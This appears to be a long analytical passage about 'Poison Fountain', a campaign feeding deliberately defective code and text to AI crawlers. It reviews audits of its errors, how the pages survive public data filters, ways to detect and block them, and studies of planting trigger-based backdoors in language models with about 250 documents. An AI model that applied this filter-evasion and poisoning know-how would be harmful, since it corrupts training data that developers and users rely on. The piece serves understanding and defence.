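The output is about half code and half text. Zhang and colleagues roughly sorted their 2,000 responses, sending 1,003 to the filters for code and 968 to the filters for text. They set aside the remaining 29, which were mixed or unreadable to the software. Early coverage described the output as code. Futurism, for example, repeated the description from The Register's source of code with logic errors.

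The description may have been accurate in January. Nobody appears to have published a large sample from that month, and the developer has changed the generator many times since. But the output included text before August. Of the 14 documents Common Crawl captured from the service in the first half of the year, ten were code and four were text.

Much of the text is about software. Of 50 text documents the researchers examined, 41 took the form of technical documentation and seven the form of news. One document recommends a way of handling time zones in "Python 3.20+", a nonexistent version of the programming language. Someone who glanced at a few such pages could easily remember them all as code.

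The code is written in several programming languages. The median document has 130 lines and four functions, compared with 66 lines and two functions in The Stack, a large collection of public source code. Nearly all of the code (99.7%) follows the grammar of its programming language, about the same share as real code.

### A sample from January

Another reader of the Hacker News thread thought that AI companies could use a language model to detect the poison. Someone replied with a Python program from the service and asked whether anyone could spot its main errors at a glance. The program calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite.

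The correct calculation takes one line. Imagine looking from the satellite to the horizon. The line of sight just touches the Earth there, so it meets the Earth's radius at a right angle. The satellite, the point on the horizon and the Earth's centre form a right-angled triangle, and its longest side is the Earth's radius *R* plus the satellite's altitude *h*. The angle θ between the horizon and the point straight below the satellite is therefore given by

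sin θ = *R* / (*R* + *h*)

The Earth's mean radius is about 6,371 km, and the program uses an altitude of 552 km for a Starlink satellite. The sine is then 6,371 / 6,923, or about 0.920, and the angle is about 67 degrees.

The poisoned program sets the radius to 7,381 km and subtracts the altitude instead of adding it. It then divides 7,381 by 6,829, gets about 1.08 and tries to compute the angle with that sine in Python. A sine can't be greater than 1, so the program stops with an error.

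| Part of the program | As served | Correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's radius | 7,381 km | About 6,371 km |
| Satellite's distance from the Earth's centre | Radius minus altitude | Radius plus altitude |
| Formula in the comments | arcsin(R % (R + h)) | arcsin(R / (R + h)) |
| Worked example in the comments | arcsin(6470/6920) = 67.4° | arcsin(6370/6920) = 67.0° |
| Name of the angle in the comments | "half+angle" | "half-angle" |

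The comments, which are notes for human readers that Python ignores, also contain mistakes. Their formula uses a percent sign instead of a division sign, which in Python gives the remainder of a division, so a programmer who copied it would get another impossible sine. The comments correctly add the altitude, though, and combining that sum with the code's division gives the right formula.

The wrong radius is harder to notice. If the program added the altitude correctly but kept the radius of 7,381 km, it would run and report 68.5 degrees. That is off by only a degree and a half, so it looks plausible, and only someone who knew or looked up the Earth's radius would notice. At high altitudes, the subtraction can also produce a wrong answer without crashing the program. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, the program as served reports an angle of about minus 15 degrees instead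 of the correct 8.7.

These mistakes also suggest how the service worked in January. The 6,920 in the worked example is the sum of 6,370 and 550, so the original comment almost certainly had 6370 where the poisoned one has 6470. A writer would be unlikely to type "half+angle", but a program that swaps arithmetic signs would easily produce it by treating the hyphen as a minus sign. The 67.4 degrees could be another planted error or a mistake by the original programmer.

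One reader answered the challenge by listing wrong constants, inverted operations, self-contradictory comments and incorrect formulas. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter recalled Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*, in which businesses flood a future internet with bad data. In the novel, the worst kind is an almost perfect document with one important error. The satellite program is cruder. It has at least five errors in a couple of dozen lines and doesn't run for a Starlink satellite.

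Zhang and colleagues chose an example that comes closer. It is written in Swift, Apple's programming language, and saves a description of a software package, which may include a list called "Manifests". A correct program would save the list if there is one and otherwise write a null, which marks a missing value. The poisoned version swaps the two instructions, so it writes a null when there is a list and tries to save the list when there is none, which also produces a null. The program runs without errors and uses only real functions in permitted ways, but it never saves the list. To catch the fault, a programmer would have to save a description that includes a list, then read it back and check that the list is still there.

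### The hand audit

To estimate how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 164 code documents and 158 text documents from the August collection. Three members of the team checked each document for four kinds of defect: a nonexistent programming function, misuse of a real one, a false factual claim, and broken logic. A document counted as defective if at least two of them judged it so. They rarely disagreed on this, with a multi-rater kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.92.

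| Defect | Code (164 documents) | Text (158 documents) | All (322 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of any kind | 66.5% | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% | 59.6% |
| Misuse of a real function | 57.9% | About 22% | 40.4% |
| False factual claim | Not reported | 41.8% | Not reported |

(The 22% follows by subtraction from the other two figures in its row. The researchers published no separate rate for nonexistent functions.)

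The audit found defects in 109 of 164 code documents. Allowing for chance in the selection, the rate for all the code in the collection is probably between 59% and 73%. The range for text is 62% to 76%, which overlaps so much with the range for code that the audit gives no reason to think the text is worse.

The categories also overlap. Broken logic turned up in 93 code documents and misuse of a real function in 95, but only 109 had any defect, so at least 79 had both. Some of these presumably contain two separate errors, while in others a single error may have counted twice. The researchers list the Swift program as their example of misusing a real function, although they note that its only fault is in the logic.

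In text, broken logic can mean something less serious than a false conclusion. The published example is a phrase with scrambled word order, "serves success, your not your comfort". The audit did not grade defects by severity, so a document with one garbled phrase counts the same as a long program that loses its user's data.

The three annotators found nothing wrong with 103 of the 322 documents, about a third. Some of these may be clean, either because the generator didn't change them or because its changes did no harm. Others may contain errors that all the annotators missed. A wrong constant is hard to notice in an unfamiliar field, and high agreement doesn't rule out such errors, because the annotators may all lack the knowledge needed to spot them.

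The more serious gap is that the researchers did not audit any ordinary code by hand for comparison, though ordinary code has bugs too. They compared the two only with automated checks, and Poison Fountain did well on those. In 3.0% of its code documents, the checker could not find a piece of software that the code tried to load, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. Among Python documents that use the language's standard library, 3.4% referred to something the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8% in The Stack. These checks catch only errors that a program can find by looking up names, so they would miss the swapped instructions in the Swift example, where every name is real.

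The 66.5% therefore measures how much of the code contains errors, not how many errors the service added. It is unlikely that two-thirds of ordinary source files have faults as bad as the one in the Swift program, because people run most of that code and fix what doesn't work. But annotators looking for any misuse of any function would find some in genuine files too. They also knew that every document came from a service that promises poisoned data, which may have made them more likely to see mistakes. A fairer test would mix the service's documents with genuine ones of similar length and not tell the annotators which were which.

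### Language models as defect-finders

If a language model could do the annotators' job, a developer could check millions of documents cheaply. Several Hacker News readers assumed this would work, and one proposed giving each document to a small model and asking whether the text made sense.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on the 322 audited documents. They gave six language models the annotators' definitions, examples and rules and asked for a yes or no on each of the four kinds of defect. They settled the wording before the first run and did not adjust it to improve the results.

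| Model | Documents labelled | Called defective | Matched the human label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 322 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 322 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 322 | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 261 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 322 | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 322 | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

Kimi-K2 matched the human label on 80% of the documents, but a model that called every document defective would have matched it on 68%, well ahead of GLM-4-32B. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The annotators called 68.0% of the documents defective and Kimi-K2 called 59.6% defective, so they would have agreed on about 53% even if Kimi-K2 had assigned its labels at random. Their actual agreement was 27 percentage points higher, out of a possible 47, which gives a kappa of 0.57.

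The published figures also imply that Kimi-K2 caught about 173 of the 219 defective documents and raised false alarms on about 19 of the 103 others. A developer who discarded everything it flagged would remove most of the poison. But if it raised false alarms on genuine web pages at the same rate, which nobody has measured, the developer would also lose nearly a fifth of the good material.

Three of the models came close to the annotators' overall rate of 68.0% but flagged different documents. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, flagged 64.6% of the documents and disagreed with the annotators on 23% of them. A model like that could help estimate how much of a dataset is bad, but it would be a poor guide to which documents to remove. GPT-5.4-mini had agreed closely with human coders when it sorted Reddit posts, although recognising what a post is about is much easier than checking whether a program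 works.

The models did best on defects they could check in isolation, nonexistent functions and false facts, where their rates came closer to the annotators'. They were worse at noticing broken logic and misused functions, which usually requires reading the whole document and working out what it is meant to do. The annotators found misuse of a real function in 40.4% of the documents, while no model reported it in more than 28.6%. The gap was smaller for broken logic, which the annotators found in 59.6% of the documents and the models reported in at most 55.3%.

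These results do not show that AI can't find the errors. None of the six models was among the leading ones in August 2026, when the researchers collected the documents, and some were already more than a year old. The models also had to judge the documents only by reading them. A model that can run programs would find the fault in the satellite sample within seconds, and one that can write its own tests would have a good chance of finding the fault in the Swift program. Such checks would cost more per document and would help less with documentation, which often has nothing to run.

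### Errors that appear only once

A simpler defence would be to collect the false names and facts and search for them elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried this, originally to find out how far the poison had spread. They extracted distinctive strings from all 2,000 documents, including function names, code fragments, names of people and organisations, and claims about software versions. Then they counted how often each string recurred and checked whether it also appeared in real text and code.

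Each defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once. For example, only one document mentioned the Fort Worth Astros, and only one mentioned Python 3.20. The strings that recurred came from the clean material, so finding one on another website would not prove that the site contained poisoned text.

The researchers conclude that the service emits each fabrication once and never repeats it, but a sample of 2,000 documents is too small to show this. If the campaign met its daily target with 10-kilobyte pages, the service would produce 100 million documents a day. An error that occurs in one document in a million would almost certainly not appear twice in the sample, but it would appear 100 times a day. At that volume, a short error such as a wrong version number could recur word for word, though a long fault in program logic is still unlikely to.

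The finding also covers only exact wording. Swapped instructions, altered digits and misplaced team names could each be a common type of error even if every instance is unique. Nobody has counted the types in enough detail to tell, though their frequency affects what a model could learn from them.

Tracing the poison depends on its exact wording, and a list of known fabrications would always be out of date. The researchers also tried treating any name missing from a list of real ones as suspicious. They built the list from one half of The Stack and tested it on the other half, where all the names were genuine. The method flagged 61.5% of them as fabricated. Programmers invent new names all the time, so a name that appears nowhere else is usually just new. With no reliable string to search for, the researchers turned to Common Crawl's records of which addresses its crawler had visited and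 what it had stored.

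## Whether the pages reach training data

Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain in the first half of 2026. In tests, public curation pipelines removed between half and nearly all of the campaign's text but kept most of its code. Nobody has found any of this material in a released training dataset, but the only dataset researchers have searched contains data from before the campaign began.

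### What Common Crawl stored

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's six releases from January to June 2026 for the eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated content. They downloaded every archived page and counted only those that contained a tool's output.

| Address | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze, run by the tool's developer | 511 | 495 |
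| A blogger's self-built tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain's own service | 14 | 14 |
| Five others, including one independent Poison Fountain site | 0 | 0 |

Nepenthes probably leads in large part because it generates an endless maze. The blogger's tarpit reused a small stock of pages, including one that appeared at 13 addresses, so most of the pages captured from it were copies.

Common Crawl had no record of the independent Poison Fountain site, which may be too obscure for a crawler that favours well-linked sites. The other four addresses failed for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive saved them without their content.

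The researchers left two websites run by the developer of Iocaine out of this table because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed them. Common Crawl stored 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites. When these are counted, Poison Fountain accounts for about 0.3% of the tool output found in the archive.

The 14 documents are a minimum, because a search of known addresses misses every participating site whose owner has kept quiet.

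Even so, 14 documents is a tiny amount compared with the campaign's goal of serving one terabyte a day. At an average of 10 kilobytes each, they would total 140 kilobytes, which a service running at that rate would send in about 12 milliseconds. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.1 billion pages for that release, and June's was the same size. If the other four releases were also that size, the campaign supplied about one page in 900 million across all six.

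The calculation compares the campaign's target with Common Crawl's recorded output, because the campaign's actual traffic is unknown. Common Crawl gathered its June release between 2 and 18 June, at roughly 124 million pages a day from the entire web. The campaign's target of a terabyte a day amounts to about 100 million documents, which Common Crawl could not absorb, so nearly all of them would have to go to other crawlers.

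### What the filters removed

Zhang and colleagues tested what would happen to the pages after capture by running the documents they had collected in August through copies of four public pipelines: those of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline for the text, and that of StarCoder2 for the code. For comparison, they also processed genuine material, including 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages and 2,000 pages of technical documentation of similar length.

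| Share of text that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, pages recognised as English only | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not reported |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes text (generator trained on web pages) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

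Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the average crawled page, mainly because it is in English, while only 28.1% of the crawled pages were. Compared with English pages alone, it passed less often than average under FineWeb and slightly more often under C4. The 0.1% that passed under DCLM-baseline is a single document. That pipeline rejects most text of any kind, and kept only 1.2% of the documents that FineWeb's developers had already accepted.

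The code passed filtering much more easily. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack. The 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain and GitHub is small enough to be due to chance.

### Why text fails and code passes

The Gopher rule that most words in a document must contain a letter accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. (The figure must leave out C4, which doesn't use the rule.) A "word" here is anything between two spaces, so the line "total = 3 + 4" has five words, and only one contains a letter. Technical documentation contains many such lines.

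The rule therefore also removes genuine documentation, and at a higher rate. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as documentation and 0.3% of the genuine documentation. C4 kept about half of each.

These figures also imply that most of the text documents that pass the filters are not documentation. In the researchers' sample of 50 text documents, 41 were documentation. If that share holds for all 968 text documents, FineWeb's pipeline kept only about 13 of 794 documentation pages but about 113 of the other 174, or roughly 65%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the campaign's false news stories pass FineWeb's filters much more easily than its false manuals.

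None of the pipelines removed a document because it was wrong. Of the code documents the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 text documents they had checked. Of those 27, 23 (85.2%) were defective, up from 69.6% before filtering, although with so few documents the rise could be due to chance.

Learned classifiers were no better than fixed rules at filtering out Poison Fountain text. Applied on its own, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier rated 42.6% of the text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the crawl. Another classifier scores pages for educational value, which text can appear to have if it resembles a manual, even an incorrect one. It gave Poison Fountain an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb.

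Whether FineWeb's pipeline keeps a page can depend heavily on the page's form. The researchers rebuilt the page layout of the blogger's tarpit and filled it with meaningless text from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word according to which words tend to follow the ones before it. The pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

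The filters also missed poison that other researchers had already shown to work. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned documents from three published attacks with clean versions of the same documents. The survival rates differed by no more than 6.4 percentage points in any pipeline, and some of the poisoned sets survived at higher rates than the clean ones.

### The missing step for code

The 93.6% applies only to code uploaded to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers drew on repositories, not web pages. All ten code documents in Common Crawl passed StarCoder2's filters when the researchers tested them, but a developer using Common Crawl would normally run those pages through filters designed for text.

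Zhang and colleagues give no survival rate for Poison Fountain's code under the text pipelines, but it would probably be low. Code has many symbols standing alone between spaces, which counts against it under the Gopher rule, and few lines that end in a full stop, which counts against it under C4's.

A reader in atomic128's Hacker News thread wondered what would happen if a few thousand legitimate-looking GitHub repositories contained some poisoned files. Slopinator automates that kind of upload, but no one has published a count of how much Poison Fountain code is on GitHub. The best evidence that the campaign's code can pass a filter concerns code uploaded to GitHub, and the campaign may hardly be using that route.

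Developers may also come to filter less than these pipelines do. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on an unfiltered pool of web pages with models trained on filtered versions of it, and the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than every filtered version. A developer who trained on unfiltered pages would let in more poison, but the paper also found pretraining "surprisingly resilient", so the extra poison might not make the model worse.

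### The Nepenthes page in FineWeb

A page can be in Common Crawl without reaching a training dataset, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb itself. FineWeb uses Common Crawl's releases only up to June 2025, about six months before Poison Fountain appeared, so it cannot contain any of Poison Fountain's output. They looked for pages from the Nepenthes maze instead.

Common Crawl captured 53 maze pages in four releases in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two of those releases, which contain more than 443 million documents and could have included 36 of the captured pages. They found one, which mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, so it almost certainly came from that capture.

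Finding one page is about what the tests predict. FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages in the tests, and the release held 34 archived maze pages, so the expected count is 1.02. This is a weak check on the 3.0%, because at that rate a search would still find nothing about a third of the time (0.97^34 ≈ 0.36). But the page proves that an anti-AI tool's output can get from a website into a dataset that developers use.

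The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for Poison Fountain. Four of its 14 archived documents are text. If a new version of FineWeb included the releases from the first half of 2026 and kept 13.0% of such documents, the expected number in it would be about 0.5. About two would pass C4's rules, and almost certainly none would pass DCLM-baseline's.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a different route, comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt to place a comment on a page would put poison into a training dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

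P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with poison. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters used for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one in 750 pages. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

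Site owners who join Poison Fountain control the whole page, so they don't need a comment form, but they can only use their own sites, while a commenter can choose a popular one. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and their formula leaves out the chance that a crawler visits a page in the first place. Getting crawlers to visit has been Poison Fountain's main obstacle so far.

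### Would simple statistics catch the pages?

One sceptic in the Hacker News thread thought basic techniques would easily catch the poison, listing entropy, unusual frequencies of short word sequences, and readability scores. The commenter predicted that the methods search engines used against Markov-generated spam 20 years ago would remove most of it.

Perplexity is a direct test of part of this claim, since it is a form of entropy. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

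perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

Zhang and colleagues used a small model called DistilGPT2 to measure perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. The median was 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb's. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 31 has a perplexity of 31. Poison Fountain's text was also more predictable than FineWeb's to two larger models. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity would therefore reject more of FineWeb's text than Poison Fountain's.

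A few small errors barely change a document's perplexity because the formula averages over all its tokens. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 31, and one typical token is replaced with a wrong one to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. The sum of logarithms changes by about 8, but dividing by 1,000 reduces the change to 0.008, so the perplexity rises to only about 31.3. Ten such errors would raise it to about 33.6, still well below FineWeb's median.

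The comparison slightly overstates how well Poison Fountain's text blends in. Documentation is repetitive and uses stock phrases, so a low score is expected, and the campaign's text may still score higher than genuine documentation. A developer could also look for sudden peaks within a document instead of its average score, but unusual names and version numbers cause peaks in genuine text too.

The sceptic was right about Markov text. After software stripped out the page code, a perplexity filter rejected about 99% of Nepenthes pages. None of the four public pipelines includes such a filter, but a company could easily add one.

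Nobody has published a test of the other statistics on the sceptic's list, or of a detector trained on Poison Fountain's own output. The evidence so far shows that general-purpose filters miss the errors. A trained detector would have the best chance of catching them, because a generator that damages genuine documents may leave recurring patterns, like the plus sign in January's "half+angle".

### Blocking the source

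Another reader in the thread asked whether the websites involved would be easy to block. A single blocklist entry would remove all 14 documents in Common Crawl, because they all came from the service's own address. FineWeb's pipeline already starts with a filter on web addresses.

Relaying makes this harder because a developer has to identify each participating site separately. Zhang and colleagues found all three addresses with captured output by watching the communities where people announce their tools, and they suggest this approach. It misses sites whose owners don't announce them.

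Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, which defeats the list of fingerprints of known poisoned files that one reader expected AI companies to compile. This does not hide the source and may even reveal it, because two requests to the same address return unrelated documents, whereas an ordinary website usually returns the same page, perhaps with a new advertisement.

A company could also request an address that shouldn't exist. Most websites would return an error, but the service returns a document for any address. Participating websites show their usual pages to people and poison to crawlers, so a company could fetch a few pages under its crawler's name and again through an ordinary browser, then compare them. For comments, Graf and colleagues similarly propose that developers compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new material from users as riskier.

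These checks need only a few requests per site and don't require reading every page. They would raise some false alarms because news sites change constantly and many sites treat bots differently for good reasons. Their effectiveness would also depend on which requests a site's owner forwards. No published study appears to have tried them on participating websites.

An AI developer that blocks a whole website also loses its genuine pages. For a few small sites, that loss is negligible. It would matter if large sites with unique material joined the campaign, but there is no sign that any have. Some owners would welcome a block, because they joined to get rid of the crawlers.

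Relaying is thus the stronger of the campaign's two protections, but it needs many participants who don't disclose their sites. Reddit users had disclosed one independent site by mid-June. A developer who blocked that site and the service itself would have blocked every source the researchers found.

### Checking whether the content is right

A correctness check would work wherever the poison came from, but it is expensive at scale. Having a language model read a dataset of 10 trillion tokens once would cost $1 million at 10 cents per million tokens, or $30 million at $3 per million. Large companies could afford the cheaper check, and could save money by checking only pages that had passed every other filter.

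Anthropic has scanned an entire pretraining corpus in this way for dangerous information about weapons. Its best classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of bad documents a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are actually bad, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the company used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

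The small loss in accuracy is encouraging for developers, but recognising that a page is about weapons is easier than spotting broken logic. Broken logic was a weak point for the six models that Zhang and colleagues tried on Poison Fountain's output.

Tools that scan code for security holes are of limited use here. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which disguised insecure code got past five such tools, detectors based on language models, and human readers. The attackers in those experiments hid known kinds of vulnerability, whereas many of Poison Fountain's errors are ordinary bugs that security scanners don't check for, such as a list that never gets saved.

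Yan and colleagues check the finished model instead of its data. Their program, CodeScan, gives a model many harmless programming tasks and adds the same word or symbol to the end of each. If the same code structure keeps appearing in the answers, a language model checks whether it is insecure. CodeScan identified poisoned models with more than 97% accuracy across 117 models. It relies on the attacker having trained the model to produce one particular insecure structure. Poison Fountain's errors differ from document to document, so there may be no single structure to find.

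Developers could also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some do, which doesn't require identifying the poison. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions. By analogy, rewriting would probably repair Poison Fountain's scrambled sentences and leave many of its wrong facts in place, though nobody has tried it on the campaign's output.

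### What developers disclose

AI companies have published a little more about their training data since the EU's AI Act began requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for these summaries. Enforcement of the requirement began on 2 August 2026.

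The summaries show that leading developers use sources that could contain the poison. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, datasets available through GitHub, and the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot. ClaudeBot collected pages for the model from March 2024 to July 2026, which includes the campaign's first seven months. The crawled material includes technical documentation and open-source software, both of which Poison Fountain imitates. OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl among the training data for GPT-5.5.

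The companies describe their defences only in general terms. Anthropic's summary lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content. It does not mention poisoning or tests of whether code works, and the optional box for other information about data processing contains only "Not applicable". The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions several cleaning methods, "including deduplication and classification". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering of public datasets, which include source code.

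Public pipelines also use quality filtering and deduplication, and they let the campaign's code through, but the companies' versions could be much better. The word "classifier" alone doesn't specify whether the tool looks for spam, poison or bad code.

Other developers disclose similarly little. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 published summaries and 46 models for which its researchers found none. They graded the summaries they evaluated for usefulness, from A+ to F, and gave those for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a D+.

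The lack of detail is weak evidence that companies have no defence against Poison Fountain. The template covers the content of training data, and describing a detector would help poisoners evade it. Zhang and colleagues did not test any company's private pipeline, and Graf and colleagues warn that the large laboratories' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they fetch, how often they fetch it and what they filter. A private crawler may have stored far more than 14 of the campaign's documents, and its owner may have discarded them all.

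## What experiments show about damaging a model with bad data

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a model on Poison Fountain's output. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its documents but did not train a model on them. Any estimate of the campaign's chances therefore has to rely on experiments with other kinds of bad data. A few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor in those experiments, but researchers who lowered models' overall performance usually altered a large share of the training data, often a tenth or more.

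### The 250-document study

The founders rely on an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for each of the largest. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by a run of random tokens.

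The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a level at which the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

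The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed stayed about the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

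Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally. In a second experiment, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Similar-looking phrases did not cause the switch. This precision is useful for planting a backdoor but not for Poison Fountain, which is trying to make models worse for everyone.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also tested the effect of doubling the clean data on only the two smallest model sizes. Anthropic's summary said the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to produce than gibberish.

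The company also argued that the finding is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting their pages into a training dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer. Poison Fountain faces the same difficulty, since Common Crawl captured only 14 of its documents in half a year.

### Why scattered errors need a larger dose

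As a first approximation, a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, so an answer given by 1% of the relevant documents gets a probability of 1%. Real models are more complicated. On this approximation, the effect of 250 poisoned documents depends on what they contain and how many correct documents cover the same point.

| Content of the 250 poisoned documents | Correct documents on the same point | Probability of a poisoned answer |
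|---|---|---|
| All put gibberish after the made-up word "quillmoss" | 0 | 250 / 250 = 100% |
| All give April 31 days | 100,000 | 250 / 100,250 ≈ 0.25% |
| Each makes a different error on a well-known point | 100,000 for each point | 1 / 100,001 ≈ 0.001% |
| Each makes a different error on an obscure point | 3 for each point | 1 / 4 = 25% |

If 250 documents each contain a different error on a well-known point, they have almost no effect, because 100,000 correct documents contradict each error and none of the other 249 repeats it. Most of Poison Fountain's errors are probably of this kind, since no confirmed defect appeared twice in the August sample. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many documents the campaign needs.

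The campaign is more likely to succeed with obscure subjects, such as a new programming library that only a few pages describe. Even there, a model that always picks the most probable answer would still be right, and 250 errors would affect only 250 obscure points.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how models treat contradictory answers. The main experiments used small models and 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these proportions would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

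When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so the model did not favor it. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution got 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent false rule. The exception was a separate test in which the correct solution got 55.6% against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

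These results are mostly bad news for Poison Fountain, because models trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and varied errors still give the correct solutions more probability. But the difference is small, and that many errors still do a great deal of harm. The larger models gave correct solutions 96 to 99% of the probability when trained on correct solutions alone, about 40 percentage points more than when half of the solutions had random errors. The models followed the proportions in their data fairly closely, with a modest bias toward correct solutions. When Krestnikov used four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one got 36.1% of the probability instead of the 20% that the proportions alone would give.

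Errors do more damage if a model can predict them. In another test, one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared in the training data. The correct solution's share then fell to 43–45%, but it was still more probable than that wrong answer.

Some of Poison Fountain's errors might follow predictable patterns, but nobody has counted them. If its generator always swapped the two branches of an if-else statement, for example, a model could learn the swap as a rule even though every program was different. A detector could learn the same rule, and varying the errors to make them harder to filter out would also make them harder for a model to learn.

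### How much noise a model can absorb

Many scattered errors could still make a model worse in general, even if it learned none of them individually. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) tested the extreme case, in which the bad data is pure noise. Making 20% of the dataset random noise raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only about 1%. Loss is an imperfect guide, since the paper also reports a case in which a model with a lower loss was 1.5% less accurate on practical tasks. Random noise is also easy to tell apart from real text, but Poison Fountain's fluent documents may be harder for a model to separate from good ones.

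Noise can also have a much larger effect. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which noise reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20, though seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk.

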